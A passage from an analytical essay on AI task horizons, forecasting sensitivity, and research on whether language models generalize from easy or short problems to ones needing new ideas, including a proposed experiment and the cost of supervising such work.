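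But the reply doesn't show that growth must stay exponential. An agent that slips on 1.7% of steps has a 50% horizon of 407 steps if it catches 90% of its slips. The horizon rises to about 510 steps if it catches 92%, 680 at 94%, 1,020 at 96% and 2,040 at 98%. Each two-point increase in the catch rate adds more steps than the last, though the horizon stays finite. The training results offer little sign that systems are close to catching every slip, but those results come from small models.

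The argument for unlimited horizons also requires AI systems to be more reliable than the people in METR's data, whose horizon was finite.

How evaluators score a task can matter as much as the agent's skill. If an agent programs a game with 100 levels and each level works 90% of the time, it will pass 99.9% of the time when the task requires at least 80 working levels, but only about once in 38,000 attempts when it requires all 100. Occasional mistakes on long tasks sharply lower the pass rate only under the stricter rule, and METR's tasks appear to include some scored each way.

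### What this does to forecasts

The forecasting group AI Futures has a model of AI progress in which much depends on a number called d, the factor by which each doubling of the time horizon becomes harder or easier than the one before. If d is 1, every doubling requires the same amount of progress and growth is exponential. If d is below 1, doublings come faster and faster. When progress continues at a constant pace and the first doubling takes T months, all the later ones fit into a finite time:

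T + dT + d²T + … = T / (1 − d)

A small change in d makes a large difference to when the horizon becomes unlimited. If the first doubling takes four months, this happens after 27 months when d is 0.85, after 50 months when d is 0.92, and after 33 years when d is 0.99.

The same is true of the full model. In one version, the default d of 0.92 put superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in July 2034. Changing only d to 1 moved the date beyond 2045. Another set of parameters, chosen by hand to represent an arrival in 2027, used a d of 0.85 and gave December 2027. Setting d to 1 moved that date to November 2034.

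AI Futures argues for a value of d below 1 partly on the grounds that horizons must become unlimited. This argument only weakly supports the early dates, because it assumes that unrecoverable errors will disappear along with missing abilities. If a forecaster expects slips to remain the main limit, the argument gives them no reason to set d below 1, though better error correction still could.

Measured horizons can't settle whether skill on short tasks carries over to long ones if the mix of test tasks changes. Evaluators can make a task longer more easily than they can make it require a harder idea, so new test tasks may mainly be longer. The trend in horizons would then increasingly reflect how well systems avoid and fix mistakes, and it could speed up or slow down even if their ability to find ideas stayed the same.

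## Whether skill on easy problems carries over to ones that need a new idea

Studies of easy-to-hard transfer could test whether training improves a model's ability to find ideas. A clean test would keep the number of steps fixed and change only how hard the idea is to find. But some studies use "easy-to-hard" for changes in length. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) uses it for training on three-step plans and testing on five-step plans. Interpreting any of these results therefore requires knowing what made the harder problems hard.

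### The optimistic results of 2024

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave open models with up to about 70 billion parameters a few easy questions with answers and tested them on hard ones. The questions covered school science, college science, general knowledge and school mathematics. The team compared three scores on the hard questions: U with no training, E after training on easy questions, and H after training on hard ones. The share of the gap that easy training closes is

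(E − U) / (H − U)

If a model scores 50% without training, 58% after training on easy problems and 60% after training on hard ones, easy training gives 80% of the improvement that hard training does. In the experiments, this share was usually between 70% and 100%.

This study measured difficulty in seven ways, which correlated only weakly with one another. School grade mostly reflects specialised knowledge. The number of reasoning steps reflects length, with two or three steps in the easy mathematics problems and six to eleven in the hard ones. The other measures were an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer, and how hard the question was for other models to learn. None of the seven isolates questions that need a new idea.

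The training also used few examples, about ten in the prompt or 160 for adjusting the model. Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, and don't claim to have taught it entirely new skills. Third-grade science questions closed 57% of the gap on college questions, compared with 74% for eighth-grade questions. No model could learn college physics from third-grade science, so the models almost certainly had much of that knowledge already. The team could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions before.

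Easy examples can also close a large share of the gap without teaching the model to find new ideas. If ten hard examples don't teach this either, easy examples can close the whole gap while the model still fails every question that needs a new idea.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, built on the observation that judging a solution is often easier than producing one. They used MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy. They trained a solver and a reward model, which scores each step of a solution, on easy problems only. They then trained the solver further by reinforcement learning on problems of every level, using the reward model's scores in place of correct answers to the hard ones. The solver's accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% of the best earlier model,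 which was trained on all levels.

Almost all of this gain came from the easy problems. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on levels 4 and 5. These percentages imply that the test had 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones, so the trained solver got 23 more easy problems right and three more hard ones. A different training method reached the same scores without using any hard problems.

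The reward model was more useful for choosing among finished solutions. A larger solver wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem, and a vote among them, weighted by the reward model's scores, reached 52.5% accuracy. The weighting helped more on the hard problems than on the easy ones, which is good evidence that the ability to recognise a correct solution carries over to harder problems. But a vote can only choose among solutions the solver has already written, so it can't supply an idea that none of them contains.

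### Letting models define what is hard

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, challenged the optimistic results by rating questions according to which models fail them. For each of six question sets, they collected the published results of more than 4,000 models and fitted a formula that educational testers use for students. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty β, the chance of a correct answer is

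1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance on one that is one unit easier. The team sorted each set into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

Gains were largest in neighbouring groups and shrank with distance. Some models did worse on distant groups than they had before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic subjects, a model trained on the easiest tenth improved on the next few groups but did poorly on the harder half. On the school science questions that Hase and colleagues had also used, training on any one group made almost no difference to results on the others.

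The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kordi and colleagues found that human ratings of difficulty often poorly predict which questions are hard for models. The number of reasoning steps correlated at 0.49 with difficulty for models on school word problems, but at −0.08 on MATH. The "hard" questions in the 2024 study by Hase and colleagues must therefore have included many that were easy for models. The studies also used different baselines. Hase and colleagues measured how close easy training came to hard training, while Kordi and colleagues measured whether training beat no training. Kordi and colleagues had no score for training and testing at the same difficulty level, because the questions at each level were also its training data.

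Their result is good evidence against expecting training at one level to help at every other level. It is weaker evidence about what training can do in principle, since some groups had fewer than 80 questions and the models only learned to imitate given answers. The result also doesn't separate length from insight, because the formula gives each question a single difficulty. A question can be in the hardest group because it is long or obscure, or because it needs an unusual idea.

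### Larger, combined and unfamiliar problems

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities in *OMEGA* by generating their own problems. They wrote 40 templates in areas such as algebra, geometry and logic, which a program uses to produce problems of adjustable size with correct answers. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,000 problems at a time and tested three kinds of transfer.

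| What changes in the test | Training problems | Typical result on the test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The two smallest sizes | At the next size, up 53 percentage points in logic puzzles and 8 in geometry |
| Combination | Two skills, practised separately | Little or no gain for most pairs of skills, up to 15 points for the best pair |
| Strategy | Problems that a familiar method solves | Near 0% in most cases, before and after training |

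One pair of problems shows what a change of strategy means. In training, the model finds the roots of polynomials such as −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240. The familiar method is to list every fraction that could be a root, test them, and factor the polynomial once one works. The test problem is

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

Here the method gives six candidates (1, 2, 4 and their negatives), and all of them fail. The idea that solves the problem is to substitute x = t − 2/t. Most of the terms then cancel, leaving t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic in t⁵ with solutions 8 and −4. Both give x = 2^(3/5) − 2^(2/5), or about 0.196. The solution takes only a few lines, but practice at testing fractions doesn't help with finding the substitution.

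Training sometimes made the model less flexible. On one type of matrix-rank problem, before training, the model solved about 70% of the cases that called for an unfamiliar strategy. Training raised its score on the familiar cases by 56 points but lowered its score on the unfamiliar ones by 30. The only clear gain on unfamiliar problems was ten points in another category. The team read those solutions and found that the model was still using the old method, which happened to work on some of the simpler problems.

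Skill on small problems did not reliably carry over to larger ones either. In problems about greatest common divisors, training on the four smallest sizes left accuracy on the fifth at 3%, the same as without training. Sun, Hu and colleagues also looked at how DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, failed on larger matrices. Calculation made up about 65% of its reasoning on the smallest matrices and less than 40% on the largest, where it guessed more. Its calculations were more accurate on the larger matrices, so these failures can't all be slips. The model was abandoning a method it could apply.

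### What a million worked solutions did not teach

In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied which contest problems stay unsolved as training increases. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. They sorted the problems into four tiers by how well various models did on them. The table shows average accuracy, with the number of problems in brackets. The last row is a public model that another team trained from the same starting point.

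| Worked solutions in training | Easy (4) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 13.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 28.4% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 97.5% | 52.1% | 0% |
| About 1 million | 100% | 97.5% | 64.6% | 0% |

To solve the medium problems, models needed little more than the habit of reasoning at length, which they could learn from about 500 solutions on any mathematical topic. Accuracy on the hard problems improved gradually. To find out why models failed these, the team divided one geometry problem into four parts and tested each separately. One model solved the parts 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5% of the time. If the parts are independent, it should solve the whole problem 33% of the time, and it did so in three of eight attempts. This is consistent with the way errors multiply in long tasks, although here most of the risk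 came from one difficult part rather than from many small slips.

The 0.8% in the top tier is one success in 128 attempts, and training on a thousand times as much data did not improve it. In one of the four problems, each corner of a regular octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place where a red one had been. A good first step is to sort the colourings by their number of blue corners. With five or more, there are too few red places for the blue corners to move to, and with three or fewer, a suitable rotation always exists, so only colourings with exactly four need checking. DeepSeek-R1 instead kept trying to count the colourings that work for each rotation and correct for the overlaps, a standard technique that is very laborious here.

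Scores in the top tier are low partly because the team filled it with problems that models had failed. It is more informative that extra data helped with the hard tier but not the top one, though this result rests on only four problems. The top tier also tests more than the ability to find new ideas. DeepSeek-R1 could find the right count when the team asked only about the octagons with four blue corners, but on the full problem it often rushed to a wrong answer after a long attempt. Models have since solved open research problems, so the top-tier results show the limits of learning by imitation from one 2025 model, not the limits of language models in general.

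### Reinforcement learning and new methods

A model that learns by trial and error might find methods that its examples never show. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Both the puzzles and the language for describing the machines were new, so no model could have seen solutions. An open model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

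Ordinary reinforcement learning couldn't help, because no attempt earned a reward. So the team first gave partial credit for each test that a machine passed. Once the model occasionally produced full solutions, they rewarded only those. For about 450 more rounds, it solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate suddenly rose, and it eventually solved all 100 test puzzles.

This shows that training can teach a model a method it almost never found before. But the 742 training puzzles came from the same family as the test puzzles, so the same method worked on both. The team also tested transfer on a different task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. The trained models handled harder versions and combinations of skills, but still mostly failed when the test required a qualitatively different solution.

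*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) reports a related problem, in which a model learned a good strategy and then gave it up. The model is given an output and a short program that turns one string of digits into another, and has to find two inputs that produce that output. After reinforcement learning on 50,000 such tasks, it scored about 90% on programs it had not seen. It worked backwards through the program in 85% of its answers, as the researchers had hoped.

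The researchers then made the tasks harder by asking for more answers, using longer strings, or choosing programs that change the string's length. On these three harder test sets, the model worked backwards less than half the time and otherwise guessed whole strings one after another, often until it ran out of space. Its accuracy was 6% when the programs changed the string's length. When the training mixture also included programs with only one possible input, the model worked backwards nearly twice as often on the harder tests and was considerably more accurate. The added tasks were no harder and resembled the tests less, but they rewarded working backwards more consistently.

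This result is encouraging for trainers, since the choice of easy tasks affected which strategy the model kept using on hard ones. It does not show transfer to a new idea, because the model already knew how to work backwards. It also complicates the distinction between length and insight, because some of the tests changed only the length of the string, and the model switched to a worse method on them.

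### Testing both kinds of transfer at once

In *OMEGA*, the same model with the same amount of training often improved on larger problems but hardly ever on unfamiliar ones. This suggests that skill transfers more easily from short problems to long ones than from easy problems to hard ones. But the model scored differently on the two kinds of test before training, and the unfamiliar problems may have been harder for it to begin with.

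A fairer comparison would vary the number of steps and the difficulty of the idea separately. Suppose a model has to work out the code in which an old computer system stored its records from a few examples, and then convert a set of linked records. A researcher can make the task long by using forty records instead of two, and hard by choosing a code whose principle is new to the model. She trains the model only on short tasks with familiar codes, then tests it on all four combinations of length and difficulty.

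She should choose the tasks so that the untrained model does about equally badly on long ones with familiar codes and short ones with new codes. In the table, the model always recognises a familiar code and converts each record correctly 96% of the time before training and 99% afterwards, so its success rate on forty records rises from about 20% to 67%. Before training, it also works out a new code 20% of the time. If finding ideas and executing steps are one skill, training should raise that rate to about 67% too. If they are separate skills, the rate should stay at 20%.

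| Test task | Before training | After, if one skill | After, if two skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 records, familiar code | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| 40 records, familiar code | 20% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 records, new code | 18% | 66% | 20% |
| 40 records, new code | 4% | 45% | 13% |

The third row distinguishes the two explanations. The last row can mislead, because success more than triples even if the model has not become better at finding ideas. It works out the code as rarely as before but more often completes the task once it has. Many benchmarks use problems that are both longer and harder than those in training, so a gain on them may come entirely from better execution.

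A second model should train on short tasks with new codes. If there are two skills, it should get better at working out codes it has not seen, but improve on forty records only as much as its practice in converting records would explain. Without this comparison, no improvement in the third row could just mean that performance on new codes is hard to improve with any training. The researcher should also confirm that the new codes are hard because the model has to find the idea. If they are, telling the model the principle should raise its success on two records to about 92%.

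The study would need about 300 test tasks of each kind to reliably detect a rise from 20% to 30%. It would also need several training runs, because transfer can vary widely between them.

### The argument that insight is a search

There is a serious argument that easy problems and ones that need a new idea take the same skill. A person who finds a hard idea has usually tried many others first, and each attempt may consist of steps she already knows. On this view, the engineer's puzzle is a long task whose steps don't appear in the final twenty lines of code.

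In the octagon problem, for example, a solver who misses the shortcut can check every colouring against every rotation. There are 256 colourings and eight rotations, so this takes at most 2,048 easy checks, which a program can do in a moment. The best score on the top tier of AIME problems, 25%, came from a model that could run Python, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.4% without it. Other differences between the two models might also explain this gap.

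Pang and Wang similarly describe reasoning as narrowing down a set of candidates. If the answer is a six-digit string, there are a million candidates. Working out one digit eliminates nine-tenths of those remaining, so six such steps leave a single string. A wrong guess at the whole string eliminates only one candidate. Working backwards and guessing are both searches, and a good idea is one that makes the search short.

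If so, some of the skills that help with long tasks should also help with finding ideas. A searcher has to remember what she has tried and notice when an approach has failed. She also has to test ideas accurately. If testing the right idea takes ten steps and she gets each one right 95% of the time, she will complete the test correctly only about 60% of the time. If she makes a mistake, she may discard the right idea, and it will look as if she never had it. *OMEGA* reports a similar problem. In about 38% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to the smallest problems, the model had reached the correct answer and then abandoned it. Better error-checking would have fixed those failures without any new idea, and it would also help on the migration.

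The weak point of the argument is that a search needs a list of things to try. The octagon problem supplies that list. For the equation x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, a solver could try substitutions, but there are infinitely many, and she needs some reason to begin with x = t − 2/t. Even a complete list may be far too long. Guessing a string of twenty digits could take 10²⁰ attempts, which would be impractical however accurately the solver carried out each one. She needs to be able to propose promising candidates early. That ability seems different from carrying out steps without mistakes, and the matrix problems in *OMEGA* suggest that training can improve one while harming the other.

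However, a model can keep scoring zero on the hardest problems while improving at the skill they require. Suppose that solving one of these problems takes a search of 500 steps, all of which must be right. A model would succeed 0.7% of the time at 99% accuracy per step, and 61% of the time at 99.9%. Improving from 95% to 99% would greatly raise its success rate on forty-step tasks but leave it near zero on this one. This could be why the extremely hard AIME problems stayed unsolved after training. The proposed study avoids this ambiguity by starting both kinds of test at a success rate of about 20%.

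### What a supervisor has to check

The two kinds of task also differ in how much work it takes to label the results, which limits what a supervisor can train on directly. The more routine work there is, the longer it takes to check. At two minutes per migrated table, checking forty tables takes 80 minutes and checking 400 takes more than 13 hours. Checking a sample is faster, but it only estimates how common errors are. If one of the forty tables is wrong, a check of ten random tables will miss it 75% of the time, and the supervisor would have to check 38 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Her own mistakes also add up. If she wrongly rejects 1% of correct tables, she will reject about a third of all perfect forty-table migrations.

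Software can do much of this checking when the rules are explicit, and a longer task then adds only computing time. Someone still has to check each decision that no rule covers, such as whether two customer records describe the same person.

The effort needed to check an idea depends little on how long the idea took to find. To check the root of an equation, the supervisor substitutes it for x. In Pang and Wang's tasks, she runs the program once on the proposed input, no matter how many inputs the model tried. A solution to the engineer's puzzle is almost as easy to check, given a good set of tests.

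Other ideas take a lot of work to check. The answer to the octagon problem is a single fraction, 115/256, but someone who doesn't know it has to solve the problem again to confirm it. A proof in ordinary language can take experts days to read. If the idea is a plan for a long project, the only convincing check may be to carry the project out, so the supervisor has to check all the routine work too.

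When hard problems are expensive to label, training on easy ones can be the better choice, even if each example teaches the model less. Hase and colleagues compared the two on college science questions, assuming that hard questions are mislabelled twice as often as easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions. These error rates are realistic, since Hase and colleagues cite evidence that people with or studying for doctorates get up to 40% of some specialised physics questions wrong.

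*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) proposes training a model on a small number of labelled easy problems, then letting it label harder ones in stages. A model with a consistent misunderstanding may label its own mistakes as correct. The reward model of Sun, Yu and colleagues, which learned from human labels on easy problems, guards against this to some extent. But their results don't show how well it judges a correct solution that uses a method absent from the easy problems, which is the case that matters most for new ideas.

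Partial credit can make a hard idea easier to teach, as it did with the Manufactoria puzzles, but only if partial success leads towards the idea. Even on those puzzles, credit for individual tests stopped helping after about 100 rounds, when the model still solved almost none of them completely. On the engineer's puzzle, a slow program might pass all the small tests and fail the large ones. Rewarding the model for passing the small tests could teach it to write better slow programs without bringing it closer to the fast one.
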